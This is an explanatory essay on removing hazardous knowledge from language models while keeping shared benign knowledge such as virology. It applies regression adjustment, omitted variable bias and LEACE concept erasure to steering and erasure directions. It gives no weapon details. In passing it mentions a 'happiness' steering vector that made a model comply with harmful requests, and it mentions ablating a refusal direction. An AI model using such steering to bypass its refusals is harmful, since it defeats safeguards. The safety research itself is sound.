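# Removing a hazardous capability from a language model while keeping the benign capability it shares

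## Concept directions and regression adjustment

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Developers consider it mostly as a way to remove hazardous knowledge that the model picked up from its training text, such as how to weaponize a pathogen, while leaving its other knowledge and abilities intact.

A text about weaponizing a pathogen is also a text about virology. It mentions host cells and viral replication, as do vaccine papers and nursing textbooks. If an engineer finds what distinguishes the dangerous texts from ordinary prose in the model's internal representations and deletes it, the model also loses a good part of its knowledge of virology, because much of what distinguishes those texts is that they are about viruses.

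Engineers usually check the result with two multiple-choice tests. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) measures hazardous knowledge, and after a successful removal the model should score about as well as random guessing. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) measures general knowledge across many subjects, and that score should not change. Because the MMLU score is an average, an edit could ruin the model's knowledge of virology alone and hardly change it.

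Z denotes the label for the hazardous concept (the content or ability to remove), W the label for the retained concept (the benign content or ability to keep), and X what the network computes. Statisticians have long known that when two variables are correlated, a naive comparison can attribute the effects of both to the one being studied. They correct for this with regression adjustment. Applying it to a language model requires the concepts to correspond to something a regression can estimate.

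### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector for the token it is processing, often thousands of numbers long, called the activation, X. A single number in it may not mean anything on its own. A direction is a vector in the same space along which a concept changes the activations or can be read from them.

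The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity partly to a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from male to female. The pattern was less consistent than it first appeared. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one.

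Later evidence from whole networks is stronger. One group studied a small GPT model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use only a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to recover the state of the board. Probes for "black or white" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The board was linearly readable, but in terms the first probes had not used. A probe for "hazardous" should be similarly sensitive to how that label is defined. Directions can also be used to change a model's output. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. Lee and colleagues list similar results for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the latitude and longitude of places.

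Some features cannot be captured by a single direction. Several language models represent the days of the week and the months in circles, and numbers in a spiral. Relations that appear often in training text, such as country and capital, tend to have a linear form, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, tend not to. This is a concern for work on hazardous knowledge, much of which is rare in training text. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether the linear representation hypothesis is true is not a well-posed question. A claim of linearity should specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and whether the concept can be read from the activations or the model uses it to produce its output. A probe can establish only that the concept can be read.

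Recent work disagrees about how much the curved cases matter. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) examined layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 and found that dominant concepts are often roughly linear but the geometry around them is not, so a one-dimensional description loses structure. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a more linear reading. Its evidence includes a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into many rarely active directions) that learned twelve month-related features, each with its own straight direction. Curved structure appears in how strongly such features fire together, even when one ignores their directions. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) also reports that concepts with heavily correlated strengths can create non-linear structure. A hazardous concept and its benign neighbour are very highly correlated, so using a single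 straight direction for each is a working approximation that needs testing on the model at hand.

Directions overlap even where everything is linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linearly readable features can exponentially outnumber a layer's neurons. Most of those features' directions must then overlap with others, because a space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions.

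Overlap has a consequence that is easy to miss. The direction along which a concept moves the activations and the direction along which one reads the concept are different objects. Take a toy network with two numbers per activation, in which the hazardous concept adds (1, 0) and the virology concept adds (1, 1):

X = Z × (1, 0) + W × (1, 1)

Projecting X onto (1, 0), the hazardous concept's own direction, gives its first entry, Z + W, so every virology text looks hazardous. The readout (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first and returns Z alone. It has to point in a different direction from Z's own to cancel W.

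Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish a displacement from a readout by how each responds to a change of units. If the first entry of every activation doubles, a displacement's first entry doubles too, but a readout's first entry must halve to give the same answer. They cite a well-known study of refusal in chat models that estimated a single vector and both added it to activations, where its length matters, and projected it out, where only its line matters. Both interventions worked, and Yao and colleagues object only that the study reported them as evidence for one "refusal direction" without stating the assumptions that make the two uses the same thing.

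### Covariance, least squares and projection

We were given the two directions in the toy network, but in a real network we have to estimate them from labelled texts, using least squares.

Covariance measures whether two variables move together. It is calculated by multiplying each variable's difference from its own average for every example, then averaging the products. The result is positive if the variables tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Zero covariance rules out a straight-line trend, but a curved relation can still exist.

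Least squares fits the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the observed and predicted values. With one explanatory variable, the slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the explanatory one. With several, the method finds all the slopes together. The residual is the observed value minus the predicted value.

With n texts, the n values of a variable form an arrow in a space with one axis per text, unlike the activation space, which has one axis per activation entry. The explanatory variables span a flat surface through the origin, and least squares drops a perpendicular from the outcome's arrow onto that surface. The foot of the perpendicular is the fitted value, and the perpendicular is the residual. The residual is therefore at right angles to every explanatory variable, and nearly everything below follows from this. For variables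 measured from their averages, being at right angles means having zero covariance.

In capability removal the outcome is the activation, one coordinate at a time, and the labels are the explanatory variables:

X = a + βZ + γW + e

Econometricians call this the long regression. Each coordinate of X has its own slopes, so β and γ are vectors in activation space. β is the displacement associated with the hazardous concept after adjusting for virology, and γ is the displacement associated with virology. The short regression fits X on Z alone.

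### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

The long regression estimates β and γ together, which makes it hard to see what "accounted for" means. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem shows that we can split it into two simpler regressions and get exactly the same β.

1. Regress Z on W and keep the residual, Z′. This is the part of the hazardous label that the virology label cannot predict.
2. Regress X on Z′. The slope is β.

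Replacing a variable with its residual in this way is called partialling out, or residualizing. When W is a yes-or-no label, Z′ is Z minus the average Z in the text's stratum, the group of texts with the same value of W. If 40% of the virology texts in a collection are hazardous, a hazardous virology text gets Z′ = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a harmless one gets −0.4. If 5% of the other texts are hazardous, those get 0.95 and the harmless ones get −0.05. Z′ averages zero in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with W, and the second regression does not attribute the effect of virology to hazard.

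Why does the slope come out the same? Start from the long regression and subtract from every term its own regression on W. The constant and γW vanish, because W predicts itself perfectly. The residual e stays as it is, being already at right angles to W. What remains is

X′ = βZ′ + e

where X′ is the activation with W partialled out. Now e is at right angles to Z and to W, so it is at right angles to Z′, which consists of those two and a constant. A split into "slope times variable" and a leftover at right angles to that variable is precisely a least-squares fit. Hence the slope of X′ on Z′ is β. Using X instead of X′ changes nothing, because the two differ only by a piece made of W, and Z′ is at right angles to that piece.

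Both *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) and Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) stress that W must be partialled out of the hazardous label Z, while partialling it out of the activations is optional. If we partial W out of the activations but not Z, the slope shrinks from β to β × (1 − R²), where R² is the share of Z's variance that W explains. With an R² of 0.9, the estimated displacement is only a tenth of its correct size. A weaker reason to partial W out of both is that the residuals match those of the long regression only if we do this, which matters for standard errors.

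*The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result in statistics to Yule in 1907, before the 1933 and 1963 papers that gave it its name. The result is pure linear algebra and holds for any table of numbers, provided W does not determine Z completely. Ding warns against taking too seriously the common textbook description of β as the effect of one variable "holding the other constant", because algebra cannot hold anything constant. β describes how activations differ between labelled texts, but interventions are needed to test whether the model needs that difference to help with a weapon.

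The theorem also assumes that W has been measured. *Bayesian Topic Regression for Causal Inference* (Ahrens, Ashwin et al., 2021) studies cases where the variable to adjust for is hidden in text. A model has to learn that variable from the same data, so one cannot partial it out beforehand. On synthetic and semi-synthetic data, the paper's joint estimate of text features and slopes came closer to the true effect than methods that learned the features first and then ran the regression. Virology labels assigned by hand avoid this problem to the extent that they are correct, but labels guessed by a classifier do not.

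### Omitted variable bias

What happens to someone who skips the adjustment and runs the short regression? The answer takes one substitution. Regress W on Z (the reverse of the theorem's first step) and call the slope δ:

W = c + δZ + u

Put this in place of W in the long regression and collect terms:

X = (a + γc) + (β + γδ)Z + (γu + e)

Both u and e are at right angles to Z, so the last bracket is too, and this line must be the short regression. Therefore

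short slope = β + γδ

The short coefficient equals the long coefficient plus γδ, where γ is the effect of the omitted variable and δ is its slope on the included one. The product γδ is the omitted variable bias. It is zero only if the omitted variable has no effect or no linear association with the included one. Like the theorem, the formula is an identity about fitted slopes and needs no assumptions about where the data came from.

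A standard classroom example uses data on 420 California school districts from Stock and Watson's *Introduction to Econometrics* to test whether smaller classes raise test scores. Regressing the average fifth-grade score on the number of students per teacher gives a slope of −2.28, so each extra student per teacher is associated with a score 2.28 points lower. But districts with large classes also tend to have more pupils who are still learning English, and those pupils score lower on tests in English whatever the class size. The online textbook chapter *Omitted Variable Bias* shows that adding the percentage of English learners to the regression shrinks the slope on class size to −1.10. Each additional percentage point of English learners is associated with a score 0.65 points lower.

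The remaining ingredient is the slope of the omitted variable on the included one. Each extra student per teacher goes with 1.81 more percentage points of English learners. The formula then gives

−1.10 + (−0.65 × 1.81) = −2.28

which is the short slope. More than half of the apparent effect of class size belonged to something else. The two-step route gives the adjusted figure as well. Regress class size on the percentage of English learners, keep the residual, regress scores on it, and out comes −1.10.

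A surprisingly weak association was enough to cause this bias. The correlation between class size and the share of English learners is only 0.19, but the bias depends on the product of that association and the omitted variable's effect, which is strong. Adding thousands of districts of the same kind would only make the biased estimate more precise.

Adding the share of pupils who qualify for subsidized school lunches, a rough measure of poverty, moves the slope on class size a little further, to −1.00, and shrinks the slope on English learners from −0.65 to −0.12. Much of the apparent effect of language was due to poverty. Adjustment accounts only for the variables in the regression. The same formula applies to activations, where an unadjusted hazardous direction contains a share of the virology direction. Adjusting for virology does not adjust for chemistry or laboratory technique.

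### Linear guardedness

Besides estimating a direction, we need a criterion for when a concept has been removed. One natural criterion is that no predictor can recover Z from the edited activations. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from neural networks, makes this criterion exact for linear predictors.

The activations linearly guard Z if, under every convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, no linear predictor of Z does better than the best constant prediction. A linear predictor here is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. If this holds over the whole dataset, ignoring W, it is called global linear guardedness.

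Checking this by brute force would mean training every possible linear classifier. *LEACE* removes the need by proving that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of Z does better than a constant.
- Every class of Z has the same mean activation.
- Every entry of X has zero covariance with Z.

If all classes have the same mean activation and the loss is convex, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its class does not increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. For a linear predictor, that average is its value at the class's mean activation. When the classes share one mean, these values are all equal, so the replacement is a constant that does at least as well as the original predictor.

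Conversely, suppose the means differ. Giving the best constant predictor a small enough slope along the difference between them lowers the cross-entropy, so the constant is not the best linear predictor.

When Z is a yes-or-no label, the covariance of an entry of X with Z equals the share of texts that are hazardous times the difference between that entry's mean over hazardous texts and its mean over all texts. So if any texts are hazardous, the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

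This makes guardedness easy to verify by comparing two averages. It also reduces erasure to finding a map that brings the covariance with Z to zero, which has a closed-form solution. But the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. For example, an activation might have a single entry that equals 0 for every hazardous text, −1 for half of the harmless texts and +1 for the other half. Both classes have mean zero, so the guarantee holds, but squaring the entry reveals the label every time. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could compute that square.

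The regression formula implies a second weakness. Zero covariance with Z means that the short slope is zero, but it does not separately constrain β, the part of the displacement that belongs to the hazardous concept itself. After an edit that achieves global guardedness, β + γδ = 0, where β and γ now describe the edited activations. If virology is still readable along some coordinate (γ ≠ 0) and hazardous texts are still more often about virology (δ ≠ 0), then β must be nonzero along that coordinate to cancel the virology term.

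Suppose 90% of the hazardous texts and 30% of the rest are about virology, so that δ is 0.6, and virology still raises some coordinate by 2 after the edit. Since the edit makes the two groups' means equal, the hazardous concept must lower that coordinate by 1.2. Across the whole collection, no linear classifier can use the coordinate to detect the hazardous concept. Among the virology texts alone, however, the hazardous ones average 1.2 lower than the harmless ones, and a linear classifier can use that difference.

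## Estimating the hazardous direction when a benign concept comes with it

Engineers usually estimate the hazardous direction by running the model on a set of hazardous texts and a set of other texts, averaging the activations in each set, and subtracting one average from the other. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes this difference in means as the most widely used method.

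Researchers mostly use such vectors for steering, which means adding them to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) cite two side effects: a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and a direction for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. They conclude that one steering vector often mixes several concepts.

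### The mean difference as a short regression

Let p be the share of texts that are hazardous, m₁ the mean activation on hazardous texts, m₀ the mean on the others and m the overall mean. As shown earlier, the covariance of X with a yes-or-no Z is p(m₁ − m). Since m is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, the difference m₁ − m equals (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), and so

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no label. Dividing the covariance by that variance gives the slope of the short regression, which regresses X on Z alone, so that slope equals the mean difference m₁ − m₀. The research group EleutherAI proves the same identity for labels with more than two classes.

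The mean difference therefore equals β + γδ, where γδ is the omitted variable bias. When W is also a yes-or-no label, δ is the share of hazardous texts that are about virology minus the share of other texts that are.

The rest of the argument is easier to follow with numbers. Take activations with two entries, generated by

X = Wu + Zv + noise

where u = (1, 0) is the displacement for virology, v = (0, 1) is the displacement for the hazard, and the noise averages zero whatever the labels. Half the texts are hazardous and half are about virology, but the two halves overlap heavily. Among hazardous texts 90% are about virology, and among the others 10% are. In a collection of 1,000 texts, that makes 450 hazardous virology texts, 50 harmless virology texts, 50 hazardous texts on other subjects and 450 harmless texts on other subjects.

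The raw hazardous direction is the mean difference between hazardous and other texts, v + (0.9 − 0.1)u = (0.8, 1). Its entries sum to 1.8, and virology accounts for 0.8 of that, or nearly half.

An association this strong also occurs in real data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where the goal is to hide whether a patient has a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without, so δ is 0.77, close to the 0.8 in our example.

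### Splitting the covariance

He and colleagues use the law of total covariance to determine how much of the raw direction comes from comparing examples that match on the benign concept.

Split each text's deviation from the overall mean into two steps, from the text to the mean of its stratum, and from the stratum's mean to the overall mean. Do this for both X and Z, then multiply the two deviations out. Of the four products, two pair a within-stratum step with a between-stratum step. Those average to zero, because the between-stratum step is constant within a stratum and the within-stratum steps there cancel out. The remaining two give

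Cov(X, Z) = E[Cov(X, Z | W)] + Cov(E[X | W], E[Z | W])

The first term is the average covariance inside the strata. The second is the covariance due to W, which arises because virology texts have different activations from other texts and are more often hazardous. If W is binary and true for a share q of the texts, the second term equals q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀), where μ₁ and ρ₁ are the mean activation and hazardous share of virology texts, and μ₀ and ρ₀ are the same quantities for other texts.

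In the example, 90% of virology texts and 10% of the others are hazardous, so Z has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 inside each stratum. The within-stratum term is 0.09v = (0, 0.09). Virology texts differ from the rest by u + 0.8v = (1, 0.8), which is the raw benign vector, so the term through W is 0.25 × 0.8 × (1, 0.8) = (0.2, 0.16). Dividing both by the variance of Z, which is 0.25, splits the raw direction as

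(0.8, 1) = (0, 0.36) + (0.8, 0.64)

This split differs from the one in the omitted variable formula, which gives (0, 1) + (0.8, 0). Here the part that runs through W contains some of the hazard's own displacement, because virology texts are more often hazardous, which shifts their mean activation. The within-stratum part points in the right direction but has only 1 − R² = 0.36 of the full length. Partialling W out of the activations but not out of Z causes the same shrinkage. Dividing the within-stratum covariance by the within-stratum variance of Z, 0.09, restores the full length and gives (0, 1), the slope on Z in the long regression of X on Z and W.

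In the example, the hazard moves the activations the same way in both strata. If it does not, β is a weighted average of the strata's mean differences, where each stratum's weight is its size times the variance of Z inside it. In the collection where 40% of virology texts and 5% of the others were hazardous, the virology stratum gets about 83% of the weight if the two strata are equally large. A hazard that moves the activations quite differently in chemistry texts would then hardly affect the estimate, so it is worth comparing the mean differences in each stratum before trusting a single direction.

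### Regression adjustment and perpendicular vectors

An alternative is to subtract from the raw hazardous vector its component along the raw benign vector, (1, 0.8), which leaves a vector perpendicular to the benign one. This gives a different result from partialling out, although the two methods look similar and people describe both as "removing the virology component".

Both procedures subtract a multiple of the same benign vector. The regression subtracts 0.8 times it and then rescales:

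(0.8, 1) − 0.8 × (1, 0.8) = (0, 0.36), which is 0.36 × (0, 1)

The geometric fix subtracts 0.976 times it:

(0.8, 1) − 0.976 × (1, 0.8) = (−0.176, 0.220), which is 0.22 × (−0.8, 1)

The regression's multiple, 0.8, is the slope of the virology label on the hazard label, while the multiple 0.976 comes from the angle between two activation vectors. Partialling out makes the labels perpendicular in the space with one axis per text, but this does not guarantee perpendicular vectors in activation space, or vice versa. Because the regression's multiple depends only on the labels, anyone who already has the two raw vectors can compute the adjusted direction from them and a count of the labels, without running the model again.

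To measure the effect of the difference, we can delete each candidate direction from the activations by subtracting every activation's component along it. Before the edit, u and v have length 1, and the mean activations of hazardous and other texts are 1.28 apart.

| Direction deleted | Length of v left | Length of u left | Distance between the hazardous and other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, (0.8, 1) | 62% | 78% | 0 |
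| Regression-adjusted, (0, 1) | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Made perpendicular, (−0.8, 1) | 62% | 78% | 1.25 |

The geometric fix leaves as much of the hazard and damages virology as much as deleting the raw direction without correction. It also fails to make the means equal, which is the only thing deleting the raw direction achieves. After the fix, the remaining parts of u and v lie along a single line, so virology and hazard push the activations the same way and hazardous texts stand out almost as clearly as before.

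After the adjusted deletion, the means still differ by 0.8, but only because hazardous texts are more often about virology. Someone who sees the edited activations can guess Z by first recognizing virology, which is called imputation, but can do no better than someone who knew only W. The raw mean difference is the right target for global linear guardedness, as EleutherAI notes, while the adjusted direction is the right target for removing what distinguishes hazardous virology from harmless virology.

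The two corrections agree only when the geometric fix also returns v. That fix always returns a vector perpendicular to the raw benign vector, u + 0.8v, so v must itself be perpendicular to u + 0.8v. With correlated labels, this requires u and v to point partly in opposite directions by exactly the right amount, which would be a coincidence. If the labels are uncorrelated, the 0.8 becomes zero and u and v only need to be perpendicular, but the raw hazardous vector is then already v and neither correction is needed.

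Changing the units also exposes the problem. Suppose we double the second entry of every activation. The regression gives (0, 2), which is the old answer in the new units. The geometric fix gives a multiple of (−1.6, 1), which is a multiple of (−3.2, 1) in the old units, a different direction from before.

A better definition of "perpendicular" may not fix this. Some versions of the linear representation hypothesis assume concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular under a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) objects that three independent concepts cannot all stay perpendicular in a two-dimensional space, so changing one must affect another. The geometric fix also fails in the example, where u and v are already perpendicular, because correlated labels have tilted both of the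 raw vectors it starts from.

### Reading and writing directions

The vector (−0.8, 1) can still be used as a readout, which scores each text by the second entry of its activation minus 0.8 times the first. Virology texts and all other texts both score 0.1 on average, so this hazard score is uncorrelated with virology and might be useful in a monitor. However, the vector does not describe how the hazard changes the activations.

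This is the earlier distinction between readouts and displacements, and it matters here because the two standard tools estimate different things. Mean differences and regressions of X on the labels estimate displacements, or writing directions, while the weights of a linear classifier trained to predict Z from X are a readout, or reading direction.

Noise changes the least-squares readout of Z but not the hazard's displacement, which is always v. If each entry in the example carries independent noise with variance 0.25, the readout is proportional to (0.59, 1). The first entry contains only virology and noise, but it gets considerable weight because a text about virology is probably hazardous and the second entry alone is unreliable. With no noise the readout would be (0, 1), and as the noise grows it approaches (0.8, 1).

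A classifier can also put weight on dimensions that contain no trace of the concept. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains this problem for brain recordings, where a decoder may put weight on a source with no relevant signal to cancel noise it shares with another source. The readout (1, −1) in the earlier toy network cancelled virology in the same way.

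*An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the standard conversion from a classifier's weights w to a pattern a as a = Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) likewise replaces classifier weights with patterns for concept vectors in neural networks. It reports that this gives better estimates of the true concept direction and better results when correcting models that rely on artefacts in their data.

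The conversion removes the influence of the noise but leaves the virology component in the direction. If w is the least-squares readout of Z, then Σw is exactly the covariance of X with Z, which is proportional to the raw mean difference. In the example, multiplying (0.59, 1) by the covariance matrix gives a multiple of (0.8, 1), which is the direction from the short regression. *Navigating Neural Space* leaves disentangling correlated concept directions to future research.

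A correct writing direction may still fail to control what the model does. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested mean-difference steering on 24 families of yes-or-no concepts. Steering failed where a layer encoded a concept nonlinearly. It failed because the direction separating the two groups did not line up with the map from activations to output words, a mismatch that a regression on labels cannot reveal.

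### Omitted variable bias in deep networks

So far the model of the activations has been linear, with the labels as explanatory variables. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version of the bias formula for the reading side, where a network predicts an outcome from its input, and they do not need linearity. Let Y be the outcome and W the variable to control for (in their own notation it is Z), and suppose the two contributions add up:

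E[Y | X, W] = b + f(X) + g(W)

Here f and g can be any functions that average zero and have finite variance. A network that sees only X and minimizes squared error aims at the average of Y given X. Averaging the equation over W for a given X shows what it learns, apart from the constant:

f(X) + E[g(W) | X]

The second term, the omitted variable bias, is the part of W's contribution that X predicts. It is zero only if X does not help predict g(W). If Y is the hazard label and X the activations, a probe trained without W attributes to the activations whatever the subject of virology contributes to the label.

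Controlling for W removes this bias, but f(X) may still vary with W. Pfeuffer and colleagues split f(X) into a mediated part, E[f(X) | W], which W can predict, and a residual part, the rest. In their medical setting, age may change the brain, and those changes may raise the risk of a disease. Whether to keep the mediated part depends on the question. Many existing methods discard it by default because they force a network's predictions to be uncorrelated with W. The paper proves that these methods usually miss the residual part too. For instance, regressing W out of the finished predictions generally leaves some of the bias, because the network has already mixed it into f(X).

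The test used simulated images containing three stripes. The brightness of the first stripe followed the confounder but didn't affect the outcome, the second followed the confounder and did affect the outcome, and the third affected the outcome independently of the confounder. Networks trained without controlling for the confounder stayed biased regardless of the amount of data, and the bias grew with the confounder's effect. The paper's method refits the network's last layer with W as an additional explanatory variable. Its estimates converged to the correct f(X) at every strength of confounding, though more slowly with more confounders.

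They also used brain scans from the UK Biobank to predict high alcohol consumption, after resampling the training data so that consumption depended on age. On test data without that dependence, the uncontrolled network's AUC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) fell from about 0.70 to 0.62. Refitting with age recovered most of the loss, as long as the last layer was fitted on different data from the rest of the network. LEACE and other methods that remove age from the features after training recovered only a small part.

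The estimates of f(X) did not converge in the simulation where the images encoded the confounder perfectly. That simulation is the one most like a large language model, which very probably encodes well whether a text is about virology. If W can be computed from X, any part of g(W) can be moved into f(X) without changing the fit, so the two cannot be separated with any amount of data. Regressing the activations on the labels avoids this problem because it requires only that W does not determine Z, however clearly the activations encode W. This is a good reason to do the adjustment on the writing side.

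Wrong labels are a problem on either side. Pfeuffer and colleagues find that when the control variable is measured with error, the estimate lies between the one with no control and the one with an error-free control, and more data does not help. If a classifier assigns the virology labels in our example and gets a random 10% of them wrong, adjusting for those labels changes the direction from (0.8, 1) to (0.49, 1), which removes less than half of the bias.

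### Choosing what to adjust for

It is a mistake to label everything one can and adjust for all of it, because adjusting for some variables moves the estimate further from the effect of interest. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects to show whether adjusting for each candidate variable improves the estimate or worsens it.

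Virology is a good control by their criteria because the subject of a text affects both how likely the text is to be hazardous and what the activations look like, which makes it a common cause.

A label for an ingredient of the hazard is a bad control. Suppose that 80% of hazardous texts and 10% of the others, whatever their subject, explain how to turn a liquid into a fine aerosol, and that such an explanation moves the activations by a vector a. Regressing on Z and W gives v + 0.7a, which includes the aerosol knowledge to the extent that it goes with the hazard. Adding a label for aerosols to the regression gives v alone. Deleting v then leaves a in place, so the edited model keeps part of the hazardous capability. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias. Controlling for any consequence of the ingredient causes a weaker form of the same bias. If hazardous texts are hazardous largely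 because they give instructions, adjusting for a label such as "contains step-by-step instructions" protects the instructions from deletion, even though the label seems to describe only style.

Adjusting for an ingredient such as aerosols is correct if one wants only the part of the hazard's effect that does not pass through it. But inhaled medicines also use aerosols, and no statistic computed from the texts can show whether aerosols belong to the hazard or to the benign knowledge. Someone has to decide which abilities the model should keep and choose the controls accordingly.

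A less obvious mistake is to compare hazardous with harmless requests only among those a chat model refused. The model must have refused the harmless ones for some other reason, such as abusive language, so the comparison would subtract abusiveness from the hazardous direction. Cinelli and colleagues describe a famous case of this error from epidemiology. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. A plausible explanation is that a non-smoker's underweight baby has some other cause for its low weight, such as malnutrition, that may be more deadly than smoking.

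Some variables, perhaps including the website a text came from, predict the hazard label well but have no effect of their own on the activations. Adjusting for such a variable doesn't help, and in a linear model it amplifies any bias left by concepts missing from the regression.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

Some concepts will always be missing from the labels. An engineer can label virology and chemistry and still overlook an academic tone or a habit of citing patents. The omitted variable formula bounds the bias that these missing concepts can cause. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarize this bias, γδ, as the hidden variable's "impact times its imbalance".

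The running example is a study of civilians in Darfur, which found that people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of pro-peace attitudes. A critic might suspect that people in the village centre were more exposed to attack and also had different attitudes. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, the critic would have to argue that living there raises the index by about 0.4 to explain away the whole finding.

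Tone has no natural unit, so Cinelli and Hazlett restate the formula in shares of variance. For one entry of the activation, the size of the bias is

√(R²ₓ × R²_z / (1 − R²_z)) × sₓ / s_z

Here s_z is the standard deviation of what remains of the hazard label after adjusting for W, and R²_z is the share of that remainder's variance that the hidden concept explains. Likewise, sₓ is the standard deviation of what remains of the entry after adjusting for both labels, and R²ₓ is the share of that remainder's variance that the hidden concept explains.

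In the running example with noise of variance 0.25, sₓ is 0.5 and s_z is 0.3. A hidden concept that explains 10% of each remainder can shift an entry's slope by 0.18. If the activation had a third entry that the hazard does not affect, the estimate could be (0, 1, 0.18) instead of (0, 1, 0), a tilt of about ten degrees. The error can be much larger in real activations, which have thousands of entries. Shifts of this size in 100 of them would add up to a false component longer than v. The bound is therefore more informative for a particular score, computed along a direction fixed in advance, than for the whole vector.

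For routine reporting, Cinelli and Hazlett also propose a single number, the robustness value. A hidden concept would have to explain this same share of what is left in the outcome and in the hazard label to reduce the estimated slope to zero. For the second entry in the example, it is about 45%. In their extreme scenario, the hidden concept explains everything left in the outcome, and would then need to explain only 26% of what is left in the hazard label to reduce the slope to zero. Neither figure improves as the number of texts grows.

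One way to judge whether 45% is a lot is to compare it with a labelled concept. If an engineer can argue that no unlabelled concept is as strongly associated with the hazard as, for example, chemistry is, the regression's figures for chemistry give a bound. Cinelli and Hazlett warn against reading those figures directly off the output, because the hidden concept distorts them too. They derive a corrected comparison.

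*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends these bounds to models in which the control variables act in any nonlinear way, including models fitted by machine learning. Its formula has an extra factor, the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the two regressions. Setting this correlation to its maximum of 1 gives a worst case. In one of the paper's examples, the treatment is the square of a hidden variable, which also explains all the remaining variation in the outcome, but the bias is zero because the variable and its square are uncorrelated.

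By the same formula, when the known concepts we adjust for explain more of the hazard label, less variation remains to estimate from, and a given hidden concept can distort the result more. In our example, adjusting for virology reduces the standard deviation of the hazard label from 0.5 to 0.3. If the shares of explained variance and the spread in the entry stay fixed, this multiplies the possible bias by 1.67.

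People usually label whole documents, but each token has its own activation, so thousands of activations share a label. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts sensitivity analysis to treatments assigned to whole groups by measuring the outcome's spread across group averages. The equivalent here would be to average the activations over each document first.

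### Matched pairs

Pairing each hazardous text with a harmless one on the same subject during data collection avoids the imbalance, so it needs no later correction. Virology is then equally common in both sets, δ is zero, and the plain mean difference equals β. Well-matched pairs also balance unlabelled properties, such as length or tone, which regression cannot adjust for.

Existing texts may not supply enough partners. The 1,000 texts in the example include 450 hazardous texts about virology but only 50 harmless ones. Using each text at most once gives 50 pairs about virology and 50 about other subjects, which leaves 800 texts unused. One can instead use each harmless virology text nine times, which makes the estimate depend heavily on 50 documents, or write more harmless virology texts.

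Good pairs are hard to write. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and framing as well as in the intended concept, and treats constructing the contrast as a central problem of steering. The prompt template can also affect the vector. Researchers often extract steering vectors from multiple-choice questions, where the only difference within a pair is which answer follows. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that models were easier to steer towards the desired answer when it carried a particular letter, A for some datasets and B for others. The paper hypothesizes that some vectors encode such spurious factors. Assigning the letters evenly within each class would remove the imbalance.

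Chu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models*, argue that the difference between two prompts can be biased even when the rest of their wording is identical. Their example is the pair "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings". They say the model has learned to associate weddings with happiness, so the shared words already push the representation towards "love". If the effects of words on the activations simply add together, subtraction cancels the contribution of the shared words and removes this bias. But the objection holds if "hate" moves the activations differently in a sentence about weddings than in one about taxes. Pairs about a single pathogen could likewise give a direction that suits only that pathogen. Pairs on many subjects would at least estimate an average effect, and comparing the differences across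 subjects would show how much the effect varies.

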